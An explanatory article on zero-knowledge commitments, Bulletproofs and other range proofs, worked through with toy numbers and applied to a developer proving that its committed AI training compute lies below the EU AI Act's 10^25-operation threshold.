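# Zero-knowledge range proofs and zkSNARKs for verifying committed claims about AI models

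## What does it mean to prove something about a committed value?

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a claim is true without revealing anything else. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Lavin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) credits Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff with laying the groundwork in the 1980s. Such proofs often come with a commitment, a short published string that fixes a hidden value so that the prover cannot change it later. Electronic cash, anonymous credentials and cryptocurrencies used the combination first. Researchers now apply it to AI models, whose weights, training data and training budgets developers mostly keep secret. The two tools that matter most here are Bulletproofs, which can show that a hidden number lies in a range, and zkSNARKs, which can prove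 any statement that a program can check.

Suppose a developer has trained a model, and a law attaches duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. For example, *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities when the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The developer's figure is below the threshold, but publishing it would reveal to competitors how efficiently the company trains.

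Real companies have this worry. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, announced that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish conceded that disclosing such data puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. The announcement gave an upper bound without the underlying figures, and outsiders have to trust the company that it is true. The developer in the example wants to go further by publishing a commitment to the figure and proving that the committed figure is at most 10^25, without ever releasing the figure.

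### Hiding and binding

Publishing a hash of the figure may still reveal it. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a short string of fixed length, typically 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse a good one or to find two inputs with the same output. But if the list of possible inputs is short, a competitor can hash each one and look for the match. If a competitor guesses that the figure lies between 10^24 and 10^26 and that the developer rounded it to three significant digits, there are 1,800 candidates, which take well under a second to check. Nine significant digits would make 1.8 billion candidates, which would take a laptop some minutes. RareSkills, a site that teaches cryptographic programming, gives the example of a vote, where an attacker has only a handful of options to try.

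To prevent this guessing, the developer hashes the figure together with a long random string, called the salt. If the salt is 32 random bytes, the competitor must guess it from 2^256 possibilities to test a candidate figure. To reveal the figure later, the developer publishes it with the salt, and anyone can recompute the hash. The hidden value and its randomness are together called the opening of the commitment.

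Nobody can guess a model's billions of weights, so *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) has an AI provider publish a hash of its model's parameters as the commitment. An unsalted hash still leaks a little information, because anyone who holds a candidate file can test whether it is the committed one. They could discover, for instance, that a supposedly proprietary model is an exact copy of a public one, which an auditor might welcome.

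Christ, Baldimtsi and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of range proofs, define a commitment scheme as two algorithms. One generates public parameters. The other takes a message m and randomness r and outputs the commitment. The scheme has to meet two conditions:

- Hiding: given a commitment to one of two known messages, an adversary cannot tell which of them it contains noticeably better than by tossing a coin.
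- Binding: no efficient adversary can find two openings of the same commitment with different messages, except with negligible probability.

In *CSE107*, a lecture course at the University of California, San Diego, Thomé (2022) compares a commitment to a locked safe. Nobody can recover the contents without the key, and the owner cannot change them after handing over the safe.

### The Pedersen commitment

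A salted hash is a perfectly good commitment, but nobody can calculate with it. Torben Pedersen described a scheme in 1991 that allows a little arithmetic on hidden numbers, and according to Christ and colleagues most range proofs use it. The public parameters are two elements g and h of a cyclic group of prime order, that is, a set of elements that one can multiply together and that are all powers of a single one. To commit to v with randomness r, the developer computes

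C = g^v h^r.

A toy version uses multiplication modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Suppose g = 2, h = 3, v = 5 and r = 7. Then 2^5 = 32, which leaves 9, and 3^7 = 2187, which leaves 2, so the commitment is 9 × 2 = 18. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat after eleven steps, so they form a group of 11 elements, and exponents work modulo 11.

Real groups are vastly larger. P-256, a standard elliptic-curve group, has about 1.16 × 10^77 elements, and one element takes 33 bytes to write down. (Texts on elliptic curves write the group operation as addition, so the same commitment appears there as vG + rH.)

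The commitment hides v perfectly. For every possible v, exactly one r modulo 11 produces 18, so an observer who sees 18 and knows nothing about r learns nothing about v, however much computing power they have. But because 18 has an opening for every v, the commitment binds the developer to the original opening only if the others are hard to find. In the toy group they are easy to find. A short search shows that 3 = 2^8 modulo 23, so h is g^8, and the developer can use this to also open 18 as v = 1, r = 2, since 2 × 9 = 18.

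Conversely, anyone who holds two different openings of a commitment, (v1, r1) and (v2, r2), can compute the discrete logarithm of h to the base g, which the blogger alinush shows is (v2 − v1)/(r1 − r2). For the openings (5, 7) and (1, 2) this gives −4/5, which is 8 modulo 11. Cheating is therefore exactly as hard as finding that logarithm, and in a group like P-256 nobody knows a feasible way to do so with an ordinary computer.

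Someone has to choose h so that nobody knows its logarithm, usually by hashing a public string to a group point. A developer who picked h itself could choose one whose logarithm it knows, and later open its commitments to any figure. A large quantum computer could also find the logarithm, which would make C no longer binding, though still hiding. A figure committed today would stay secret, but the developer could open the commitment to a different one.

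The arithmetic works by multiplying commitments. Commit to a second number, v = 3 with r = 2: that is 8 × 9 = 72, which leaves 3. The product of the two commitments is 18 × 3 = 54, which leaves 8. A direct commitment to 5 + 3 = 8 with randomness 7 + 2 = 9 is 2^8 × 3^9, or 3 × 18 = 54, which again leaves 8. In general

g^v h^r × g^w h^s = g^(v+w) h^(r+s).

This suits the example because the AI Act counts cumulative computation. A developer can commit separately to the number of operations used in each stage of training, and a regulator can multiply these commitments to get a commitment to the total without opening any of them. The regulator can also divide g^T, where T is a public threshold, by C to get a commitment to the headroom T − v. The developer must then show that the headroom is not negative. Because exponents wrap around (in the toy group, −1 and 10 are the same exponent), this requires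 a range proof, which is a zero-knowledge proof that a committed number lies between two public bounds.

### Merkle roots for long lists

A training set may have a billion documents, and publishing a separate commitment to each would be impractical. A Merkle root commits to the whole list with one hash. The developer hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root, unless the developer can find two inputs with the same hash.

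To check that a document is in the list, a verifier needs the document and the neighbouring hash at each level on the way up. The verifier uses these to recompute the path and compares the result with the published root. A list of eight entries requires three neighbouring hashes, and a list of a trillion requires 40, or 1,280 bytes at 32 bytes each. If entries are guessable, each needs its own salt, for the same reason as before.

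Checking an entry this way exposes that entry. For a claim about hidden entries, the developer has to prove in zero knowledge that entries satisfying the claim exist, with paths that lead to the root. A root also allows auditors to choose their questions after the developer has committed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit that follows this order, though its commitments may take a different form. The provider first commits to its dataset and weights. Auditors then request the result of some function of them, with a proof that the provider computed it correctly.

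### Statement, witness and the guarantees

Every proof of this kind starts from a statement, which is the public claim, and a witness, which is the secret data that make it true. In the running example, the statement is "the number in C is between 0 and 10^25", and the witness is the opening (v, r). An NP relation is a rule for quickly checking whether a given witness fits a given statement, even though finding a witness may be infeasible. Here the rule is to check that g^v h^r equals C and that v lies between the bounds. Much larger claims take the same form. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a method for proving claims about language model training, the relation links committed weights to public text sequences, the activations inside the network and the value of the training objective.

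The relation in the example includes a commitment, two bounds and an opening, but nothing about a data centre or training run. A developer who used 3 × 10^25 operations but committed to 8 × 10^24 can therefore produce a valid proof that the committed figure is under the threshold. Orrù and Yun (2026) write in *Sigma Proofs for Linear Relations*, a draft specification for the Internet Research Task Force, that "every guarantee is relative to the instance", where the instance is the public statement. Only evidence from outside the proof, such as hardware records or an inspection, can connect the committed figure to what the machines did.

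Within those limits, cryptographers ask for four properties.

Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement gets its proof accepted. For example, a developer whose committed figure is 8 × 10^24 will have its proof accepted if it follows the protocol.

Soundness means that a cheating prover has only a negligible probability of getting a false statement accepted, such as a claim that an unsolvable sudoku has a solution. Many practical systems are sound only against provers with realistic computing power, and Lavin and colleagues note that such a system is strictly called an argument, not a proof.

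A proof of knowledge also guarantees that the prover actually has a witness. In the sudoku example, the prover must have a solution, not just be right that one exists. This matters for Pedersen commitments because every commitment has some opening for every value. The claim that C has an opening below 10^25 is therefore true of any C, and soundness alone would guarantee the regulator nothing. The regulator needs to know that the developer holds such an opening. Because the commitment is binding, a developer who holds one opening cannot find another with a different figure. Christ and colleagues therefore define a range proof as a proof of knowledge. Formally, this requires an extractor, an algorithm that can run any successful prover's code and get the witness out of it.

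Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. After the proof, the regulator cannot tell whether the figure is 2 × 10^24 or 9 × 10^24. Formally, a proof has this property if an algorithm called a simulator can produce convincing records of the exchange without the witness. If anyone can make such records alone, seeing one reveals nothing more than the truth of the statement. Zero knowledge does not hide what the statement itself reveals. A regulator who could demand proofs for thresholds it chose could halve the interval each time, and after twenty proofs would know the figure to within about a millionth of the original range.

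### From challenges to a published proof

The classic way for a prover to show that it knows an opening without revealing it is to exchange three messages with the verifier. The version below proves only that the prover knows some opening of C, and does not prove any bound on the value. It uses the toy commitment C = 18, whose opening is v = 5, r = 7.

1. The prover picks random numbers a and b and sends A = g^a h^b. With a = 4 and b = 6 this is 16 × 16 = 256, which leaves 3.
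2. The verifier replies with a random challenge c, say 3.
3. The prover answers with s = a + cv and t = b + cr. These are 19 and 27, or 8 and 5 modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks that g^s h^t equals A × C^c. Both sides come to 16.

Suppose the prover could also have answered the challenge 5 for the same A, with s = 7 and t = 8. Anyone with both sets of answers can subtract and divide to get v = (8 − 7)/(3 − 5), which is 5 modulo 11, and can find r = 7 in the same way. So a prover who can answer two different challenges can compute the opening, and this calculation is the extractor. A prover who has no opening can answer at most one challenge per A, so the chance of success is at most one in eleven. In the groups that Orrù and Yun specify, the chance is below 2^−250. If a prover reuses a and b to answer a different challenge, the verifier can recover v and r by the same calculation.

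The simulator reverses the order of a real exchange by picking c, s and t at random and then computing the A that makes the check pass. The resulting record looks exactly like a real one. The verifier in a real exchange is convinced because it saw A before choosing c. This is awkward for regulation, because the record of an exchange with one regulator is no evidence for anyone else, since the regulator could have made it up. The argument also depends on the verifier choosing its challenge honestly at random.

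The Fiat–Shamir transform lets the prover produce a proof without exchanging messages with a verifier. In *Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, a companion draft by Orrù and Yun (2026), the prover computes A as before, hashes a label for the application, the full statement and A together, and uses the output as the challenge c. It then computes s and t and publishes the result. Anyone can recompute the hash and run the check. A cheating prover cannot choose c first and fit A to it, because any change to A changes c unpredictably. But it can try many values of A in private, without a verifier seeing the failed attempts. In the toy group, about eleven attempts would be enough, so the method is safe only when the set of possible challenges is enormous. The security argument also assumes that the hash function's outputs are perfectly random, which is an idealisation.

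In protocols with many rounds of challenges, each new challenge is likewise a hash of the statement and all the prover's messages so far. Leaving part of the statement out of the hash can let a cheating prover choose that part last, to fit the rest of the proof. Orrù and Yun call the transform "notoriously easy" to get wrong. The transform also doesn't determine where the public parameters come from. Lavin and colleagues stress that a system that needs no back-and-forth can still need a trusted setup, a preparatory step with secret numbers that would let anyone holding them forge proofs.

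The proof for the opening of a Pedersen commitment over P-256 consists of c, s and t, at 32 bytes each. The developer can post those 96 bytes next to C, and a regulator in another country can check them years later without contacting the developer.

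## How does a Bulletproof show that a hidden number lies in a range?

Range proofs became a practical need when programmers tried to hide the amounts in Bitcoin payments. Bitcoin publishes every amount so that anyone can check that a payment creates no new money, but a landlord who receives rent in bitcoin may also be able to work out the tenant's income. In *Confidential Transactions*, Maxwell credits Adam Back with proposing in 2013 to publish commitments to the amounts instead. Each 8-byte amount becomes a 33-byte Pedersen commitment. Anyone can then multiply the commitments to the incoming amounts and divide by the commitments to the outgoing amounts and the fee. If the payer chose the randomness so that it cancels, the result is 1 when the money balances.

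Exponents wrap around, so a hidden amount can be negative. In a group like P-256, −5 is equivalent to an ordinary 78-digit number. In Maxwell's example, (1 + 1) − (−5 + 7) = 0, the payer puts in two coins and creates two outputs, one of −5 and one of 7. The sum balances, but the payer throws the −5 away and has created five coins from nothing. Nobody looking at the commitments would notice.

Every output needs a proof that its amount lies in a fixed range, for example between 0 and 2^64 − 1, so that amounts can't wrap around. Maxwell's range proofs committed to each digit of the amount separately and showed that each digit was one of the allowed values. A proof for a 32-bit amount took 2,564 bytes, and the size grew in proportion to the number of digits. *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2018) gives the size of a confidential transaction with two outputs as 5.4 KB, of which 5 KB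 was range proof. Its own method still breaks the amount into bits, but the prover commits to all the bits at once and the verifier checks them all with a single equation.

### Eleven in four bits

Suppose the committed value is v = 11, and the prover wants to show that it lies between 0 and 15. That is the same as showing that four bits are enough to write it. With the lowest bit first, the bits of 11 form the vector

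a_L = (1, 1, 0, 1),

because 1 + 2 + 0 + 8 = 11. The prover subtracts 1 from every entry to get a second vector,

a_R = (0, 0, −1, 0).

(The toy group modulo 23 is too small for this example, since with eleven exponents 11 and 0 are the same. The numbers below are therefore ordinary integers. A real proof does the same sums modulo the order of the group.)

If three conditions hold, v must be in the range:

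- The entries of a_L, weighted by 1, 2, 4 and 8, add up to v.
- In every position, the entry of a_L times the entry of a_R is zero.
- In every position, the entry of a_R is one less than the entry of a_L.

The last two conditions force the entries of a_L to be bits, because x(x − 1) is zero only when x is 0 or 1. RareSkills' *Range Proof* gives the example of (2, 1, 0, 0), which fails. Subtracting 1 from each entry gives (1, 0, −1, −1), and multiplying the two vectors entry by entry gives (2, 0, 0, 0), where the nonzero first entry shows that 2 is not a bit. Without these conditions, a prover could commit to −5 and offer (−5, 0, 0, 0) as its "bits", which add up to −5.

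The prover can't show a_L to anyone, since it is just 11 in another notation. Instead it commits to both vectors with one group element:

A = h^α × g1^1 g2^1 g3^0 g4^1 × h1^0 h2^0 h3^(−1) h4^0,

where α is random. The public parameters now include a separate generator for each entry of each vector. As with h, nobody may know a relation between any of these generators, so Bünz and colleagues suggest hashing a short public seed to produce them all. Because the hashing involves no secret, a Bulletproof needs no trusted setup. The element A fixes eight numbers here, and it would fix 128 for a 64-bit value, without getting any longer.

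### Nine equations become one

For four bits, the three conditions amount to nine equations: one for the sum, four for the products and four for the differences. Checking each separately would make the proof long again. Checking only that the four products add up to zero could miss errors that cancel. zkSecurity, a firm that audits cryptographic code, gives the example of three products, 6, −4 and −2, which add up to zero although none of them is zero.

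To fix this, the verifier picks a random number y after the prover has sent A, and the products are multiplied by 1, y, y² and so on before they are added. With zkSecurity's numbers, the total becomes 6 − 4y − 2y², which is zero only for y = 1 and y = −3. The prover had to fix the products before it saw y, and y has about 10^77 possible values, so the chance that it is one of those two is negligible. Bünz and colleagues show that, in general, a vector of n entries that are not all zero passes this test with probability at most n/p, where p is the order of the group.

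The same weights deal with the four differences. This leaves three equations, in which ⟨a, b⟩ stands for the inner product of two vectors (multiply matching entries and add up the results):

- ⟨a_L, (1, 2, 4, 8)⟩ = v
- ⟨a_L − 1 − a_R, (1, y, y², y³)⟩ = 0
- ⟨a_L, a_R weighted by (1, y, y², y³)⟩ = 0

The verifier sends a second random number, z. Multiplying the first equation by z² and the second by z, and adding all three, gives one equation whose right-hand side is z²v. Some rearranging then turns the left-hand side into a single inner product:

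⟨l, r⟩ = z²v + δ

Here l is a_L with z subtracted from every entry. To get r, the prover adds z to every entry of a_R, multiplies the entries by 1, y, y² and y³, and then adds z² times (1, 2, 4, 8). The correction δ collects the terms left over from the rearranging and equals (z − z²)(1 + y + y² + y³) − z³(1 + 2 + 4 + 8). It contains no secrets, so the verifier can calculate it alone.

Take y = 3 and z = 2. Then

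l = (−1, −1, −2, −1)

r = (2, 6, 9, 54) + (4, 8, 16, 32) = (6, 14, 25, 86)

and the inner product is −6 − 14 − 50 − 86 = −156. On the other side, δ is −2 × 40 − 8 × 15 = −200, and z²v is 44, which again makes −156.

If a prover commits to −5 with the "bits" (−5, 0, 0, 0), then a_R is (−6, −1, −1, −1), and the same y and z give an inner product of −190 instead of the required −220. The gap of 30 is the product of −5 and −6. The prover could try changing the first entry of a_R so that an error in the difference cancels the error in the product. That entry would have to be −6z/(5 + z), but the prover must commit to it in A before the verifier reveals z.

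### Blinding

If the prover now sent l and r, the verifier could check the equation but could also read off the secret, since adding z = 2 to each entry of l gives back (1, 1, 0, 1). The prover therefore hides each vector behind a random one. Along with A, before it learns y and z, it picks two random vectors s_L and s_R and commits to them in a second group element, S. It then replaces l and r by polynomials in a variable X:

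l(X) = l + s_L X

r(X) = r + (s_R weighted by 1, y, y², y³) X

At X = 0 these are the original vectors. At any other point the random part masks them completely, so the prover can reveal the values of both at one nonzero point x, which the verifier chooses. The prover can do this only once, because values at two points would determine the straight line through them, and so reveal the original vectors.

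The inner product of the two polynomials is a quadratic,

t(X) = t0 + t1 X + t2 X²,

and t0 is the number that has to equal z²v + δ. The prover commits to t1 and t2 in two Pedersen commitments, T1 and T2, before it learns x. It does not need to send a commitment to t0, because the verifier can make one from the published commitment C.

In the example, let s_L = (1, 2, 2, 1) and s_R = (2, −2, −1, −1). (Real blinding vectors have entries drawn from the whole range of exponents; these are small to keep the sums readable.) Then t1 = 219 and t2 = −55. If the verifier picks x = 3, the prover calculates

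l(3) = (2, 5, 4, 2)

r(3) = (12, −4, −2, 5)

whose inner product t is 24 − 20 − 8 + 10 = 6. The quadratic gives the same answer: −156 + 3 × 219 − 9 × 55 = 6.

The verifier has to be sure of three things. One is that t belongs to the value in C, which it checks with

g^t h^τ = C^(z²) × g^δ × T1^x × T2^(x²),

where τ is a number from the prover that accounts for the randomness in C, T1 and T2. In the exponent of g this reads 6 = 44 − 200 + 657 − 495. It is the only step in the whole protocol that uses C, and so the only link between the bits and the number that the developer published earlier.

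The verifier must also check that l(3) and r(3) come from the vectors in A and S. It multiplies A by S^x and by some public factors, which gives a commitment to l(3) and r(3), apart from leftover randomness that the prover reveals as a number μ. But r contains powers of y, and the prover made A before y was chosen. The verifier therefore replaces the generator h2 with h2^(1/y), h3 with h3^(1/y²) and so on, so that the powers of y cancel.

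Finally, the verifier must check that t is the inner product of the two vectors. If the prover sends both vectors in full, the verifier can compute their inner product directly. This is already a complete zero-knowledge range proof, but it is long because a 64-bit value requires sending 128 numbers.

### Halving the vectors

The inner-product argument replaces those 128 numbers with 14 elements, solely to save space. Bünz and colleagues point out that the blinded vectors are no longer secret, so this last part of the proof only has to be sound. zkSecurity is therefore wrong to say in its tutorial that the prover cannot send the two vectors because they would reveal too much.

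Write a for (2, 5, 4, 2) and b for (12, −4, −2, 5). Both sides know a commitment P to the two vectors, which also contains their inner product as the exponent of one more generator, u:

P = g1^2 g2^5 g3^4 g4^2 × h1^12 h2^(−4) h3^(−2) h4^5 × u^6

The h's here are the adjusted ones. The prover must show that it knows such an a and b. One round goes as follows.

1. The prover cuts both vectors in half, into (2, 5) and (4, 2), and (12, −4) and (−2, 5). It takes the inner products crosswise. The first half of a with the second half of b gives −4 + 25 = 21, and the second half of a with the first half of b gives 48 − 8 = 40.
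2. It sends two group elements that contain these crosswise pairs: L = g3^2 g4^5 h1^(−2) h2^5 u^21 and R = g1^4 g2^2 h3^12 h4^(−4) u^40.
3. The verifier sends a random challenge e, say 2.
4. The prover folds each vector onto itself. The new a is e times the first half plus 1/e times the second, which is (4, 10) + (2, 1) = (6, 11). The new b swaps the factors: (6, −2) + (−4, 10) = (2, 8).
5. The verifier folds the generators to match. The new g1 is g1^(1/e) g3^e, the new h1 is h1^e h3^(1/e), and the second pair follows the same pattern. The new commitment is L^(e²) × P × R^(1/e²).

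The folded vectors have the inner product 12 + 88 = 100. The exponent of u in the new commitment is 4 × 21 + 6 + 40/4, which is also 100. The two sides now face the same problem as before, with vectors half as long. (Halves and quarters cause no difficulty in a real proof, because every number except 0 has an inverse modulo a prime.)

A second round with the challenge 1 gives a = 6 + 11 = 17 and b = 2 + 8 = 10. The prover sends these two numbers to the verifier, who multiplies them to get 170 and checks that the final commitment opens to 17, 10 and 170 with the remaining generators.

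Suppose the inner product inside P is wrong by some amount d. The prover could try to compensate by using crosswise products in L and R that are wrong by dL and dR. The errors would cancel only if e² dL + d + dR/e² = 0, which at most four values of e satisfy. The prover must send L and R before receiving e, so it again has to guess. Bünz and colleagues' security proof uses an extractor that, given the answers to four suitable challenges for the same L and R, can calculate the longer vectors from the shorter ones. By doing this at every level, it recovers the whole witness. The extractor fails only if the prover has found a relation between the generators, which is as hard as computing a discrete logarithm.

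Jonathan Bootle and others published an inner-product argument in 2016 that required six elements per round. Bünz and colleagues reduced the number to two by putting the inner product inside the commitment.

The verifier sends only random numbers in the protocol, so the prover can use the Fiat–Shamir transform to produce the whole proof alone. Ganesh, Orlandi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fiat–Shamir Bulletproofs are Non-malleable (in the Random Oracle Model)* that the resulting proof is non-malleable, which roughly means that seeing other people's proofs does not help anyone make a new one without a witness of their own. This matters if a regulator publishes the proofs it receives.

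### The size of a proof

A finished proof for an n-bit value contains the following:

- four group elements, A, S, T1 and T2;
- three numbers, t, τ and μ;
- an L and an R for each round, which makes 2 log2(n) group elements;
- the two numbers left at the end of the halving.

A proof for an n-bit value contains 2 log2(n) + 9 elements. A 64-bit value takes six rounds, so its proof has 12 + 9 = 21 elements. If each element takes 32 bytes, the proof is 672 bytes, and doubling the number of bits adds one round and 64 bytes. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) measured the same 672 bytes with a widely used Rust library. Bünz and colleagues report 688 bytes on Bitcoin's curve, where a group element takes 33 bytes. The count excludes the commitment C because the developer has already published it.

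The formula assumes that n is a power of two. For other lengths the prover can pad the vectors.

### Many values in one proof

Because a proof's size grows slowly with the number of bits, proving many ranges together saves space. For sixteen 64-bit values, the prover lays their bits end to end in one vector of 1,024 entries and runs the protocol once. The protocol multiplies each value's sum by a different power of z, from z² to z^17, so that an error in one can't cancel an error in another. The combined proof has 2 × 10 + 9 = 29 elements, or 928 bytes, whereas sixteen separate proofs would take 10,752 bytes.

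The gain is larger still for long lists. A cryptocurrency exchange that wants to show it is solvent without publishing its accounts must prove, among other things, that it has not invented accounts with negative balances to make its debts look smaller. Bünz and colleagues estimate that for two million customers, the range proofs would shrink from 13 GB under an earlier scheme to less than 2 KB. The commitments would still take up 62 MB, because there has to be one per customer.

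Several parties, such as companies, that each hold a committed number can publish a single proof that all the numbers are in range, without showing them to each other. One participant acts as dealer.

1. Each company sends the dealer its own share of A and S, made from its own bits with its own set of generators. The dealer multiplies the shares, hashes the result to get y and z, and sends these back.
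2. The companies send their shares of T1 and T2, and the dealer derives x in the same way.
3. Each company sends its blinded vectors and its shares of t, τ and μ. The dealer adds up the numbers, joins the vectors and runs the inner-product argument.

Each share is itself part of a zero-knowledge proof, so the dealer learns only that the values are in range. This guarantee holds against participants who follow the protocol but try to learn more than they should.

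This works because one company's bits do not affect another's. If three cloud providers each ran part of a training job, they could not prove a bound on the total in the same way, because none of them knows the total or the randomness of its commitment, so none can write down the total's bits. They could use general techniques for computing jointly on secret data, which Bünz and colleagues expect to be inefficient. A simpler way would be for the providers to agree on public quotas that add up to the threshold. Each would then prove that its own share is within its quota, but this reveals how they divided the threshold.

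### The compute threshold in numbers

The developer from the previous section wants to show that its committed figure for training compute is at most 10^25 operations. Counting single operations would take 84 bits, and nobody knows the figure that precisely, so the developer counts in units of 10^18 operations. The threshold T is then 10^7 units, and a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations has v = 8,000,000.

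The developer must round up, because rounding down would let a model trained with half a unit more than 10^25 operations count as exactly 10,000,000 and pass. With rounding up, that model counts as 10,000,001 and fails, while any figure of 10^25 or less still passes. If the developer rounds several training stages separately, the total can be too high by up to one unit (a ten-millionth of the threshold) per stage, but this error can't let a model over the threshold pass.

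Dividing g^T by the published commitment C gives D, the commitment to the headroom, which here is T − v = 2,000,000. The developer then proves that the numbers in C and D both lie between 0 and 2^32 − 1. The range uses 32 bits because ten million needs 24, and 32 is the next power of two. One aggregated proof of both statements covers 64 bits, so it has 21 elements and is 672 bytes long.

The proof for D enforces the threshold. If the developer had used 12,000,000 units, the headroom would be −2,000,000, which as an exponent is a 78-digit number, too large for 32 bits. The proof for C is needed because a commitment can contain a negative number, even though a training run can't use a negative amount of compute. If v were −5, the headroom would be 10,000,005, which fits into 32 bits, so the proof for D would not reveal the problem.

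This becomes a loophole when the regulator adds up stages. A developer could commit to 12,000,000 units for pre-training and −5,000,000 for fine-tuning. The product of the two commitments is a commitment to 7,000,000, which passes the threshold test. The negative number hides compute in the same way that a negative output counterfeits money in Maxwell's example. Each stage's commitment therefore needs its own range proof. The two stages and the headroom make three statements, and the developer can add a dummy one to make four, which brings the proof to 2 × 7 + 9 = 23 elements, or 736 bytes.

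Gopalakrishna built a system in which one AI agent proves the same pair of statements to another. In the test case, an agent that prepares share orders proves to a risk-control agent that a $7.35 million order is within the client's $10 million limit, without revealing the order's amount. Gopalakrishna gives the size of the threshold proof as 608 bytes, but the formula gives that size for a single 32-bit statement. A single proof covering both statements, as the complete claim requires, takes 672 bytes.

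The threshold is not part of C, which is convenient because the European threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. If the threshold rose to 10^26, the regulator would compute a new D with T = 10^8, and the developer would prove the new claim about the old commitment. The 32-bit range allows thresholds up to about 4 × 10^27 operations.

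### General circuits

Bünz and colleagues also apply the inner-product argument to arithmetic circuits, which are computations made up of additions and multiplications. The prover lists the left inputs of all the multiplications in one vector, the right inputs in a second and the outputs in a third. The proof must show that the first two vectors, multiplied entry by entry, give the third, and that the values satisfy linear equations describing how the outputs of some multiplications feed into others. Random challenges combine these conditions into one inner product, as they do for a range, and the prover halves the vectors as before. For n multiplications the proof has 2 log2(n) + 13 elements.

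Such a circuit can take Pedersen commitments directly as inputs. In the earlier system by Bootle and others, the circuit would have had to recompute the commitment, including its exponentiations. With the new version, a developer could prove, for instance, that a committed score is the average of a hundred other committed scores.

In principle, the same method could give a short proof that a committed model produced a certain answer. A language model with seven billion parameters does roughly seven billion multiplications for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. Proving that many multiplications requires 33 rounds of halving, which gives a proof of 79 elements, about 2.5 KB.

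The obstacle is the verifier's work. The verifier folds the generators in every round of the inner-product argument. It can postpone this calculation until the end, but it must still raise every generator to some power. In the blog post *Bulletproofs*, Poelstra, one of the method's inventors, counts 147 of these exponentiations for a 64-bit range proof, of which 130 involve the fixed generators. A verifier who checks many proofs at once can share those 130 among them, so each further proof adds only 17. But within a single proof, the number of generators grows in proportion to the size of the circuit. Seven billion multiplications need fourteen billion generators, which would take up about 450 GB at 32 bytes each.

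The largest circuit that Bünz and colleagues measured checks a SHA-256 hash and has 25,400 multiplications. Verification took three quarters of a second on one core of a laptop processor. If times grow in proportion to the number of multiplications, one token from the seven-billion-parameter model would take the verifier about 57 hours and the prover about two months. This estimate is rough, because large batches of exponentiations take somewhat less time per item and a server has many cores. But even a verifier a thousand times faster would need more than three minutes per token, far longer than running the model takes.

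Poelstra concedes that beyond a few thousand gates SNARKs are "the clear winner", because their verification time does not grow with the circuit, though at the time they required a trusted setup and newer cryptographic assumptions. Software support for the circuit version has also remained limited. One Rust library offers it "for experiments only", according to its documentation on Rust Digger. The inner-product argument is more widely used. Wong and teddav (2025), in the tutorial series *Bulletproofs*, note that it is part of both Kimchi and Halo 2, the general-purpose proof systems of the cryptocurrencies Mina and Zcash. For proving a language model's computation, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) names systems such as zkLLM and zkGPT, which use other methods that take much less computation to verify.

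## How do other range proofs work, and what do range proofs cost?

Bulletproofs are the most widely used range proofs, which show that a hidden number lies within a given range. Christ and colleagues sort range proofs into three families. Square decomposition represents the number as a sum of squares. Digit decomposition represents it in some base, and Bulletproofs use base 2. Hash chains apply a hash function once for every unit of the number. The families differ in proof size, speed, and whom the verifier has to trust.

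### Sums of squares

Lagrange proved in 1770 that every non-negative integer is the sum of four squares. No negative number is, so writing a number as four squares proves that it is not negative. In the running example, the headroom between the threshold and the developer's figure is 2,000,000 units, which is 1000² + 1000² + 0² + 0². The developer could commit to the four roots and prove in zero knowledge that their squares add up to the headroom. This takes four roots however wide the range is, whereas a Bulletproof has to handle every bit.

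With Pedersen commitments alone, showing that the headroom is a sum of four squares would not prove that it is non-negative, because exponents wrap around at p, the order of the group. A headroom of −2,000,000 is the same exponent as the positive integer p − 2,000,000, which is also a sum of four squares. Christ and colleagues give a small example modulo 5, where 0² + 1² + 2² + 2² = 9 and 9 is equivalent to −1.

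The method therefore needs an integer commitment, which binds the prover to an ordinary integer and not just to a remainder. The older schemes compute g^x h^r modulo N, where N is the product of two large secret primes. Only someone who knows the primes can work out after how many steps the exponents repeat. If N were 35, anyone could see that the primes are 5 and 7 and that exponents repeat after (5 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 24 steps, but nobody knows a practical way to work this out for a 600-digit N. Whoever generates N can forge proofs if they keep the primes, so these schemes need a trusted setup. The numbers modulo N are also long. According to *Sharp* (Couteau, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2022), the best range proof of this kind takes 2,424 bytes for a 64-bit value. Class groups avoid the trusted setup, but few software libraries support them.

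### Sharp and the problem of fractions

Sharp is a family of proofs that brings square decomposition back to ordinary Pedersen commitments and uses a single equation for both bounds. To show that x lies between 0 and B, the prover writes 4x(B − x) + 1 as a sum of three squares, which is always possible when x is an integer in the range. For x = 11 and B = 15, the expression equals 177 = 13² + 2² + 2². For x = 16, it equals −63, which cannot be a sum of squares because it is negative.

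The verifier rules out wrapping by checking the size of the prover's answers. In the proof of an opening, the prover answers a challenge c with a + cv, where v is the committed number and a is a random mask. If c and a are small compared with the order of the group, an honest prover's answer is small too. If squares add up to a negative number only because the sum wraps around, at least one of the numbers squared must be very large, and the answer for that number would be too large to pass the check.

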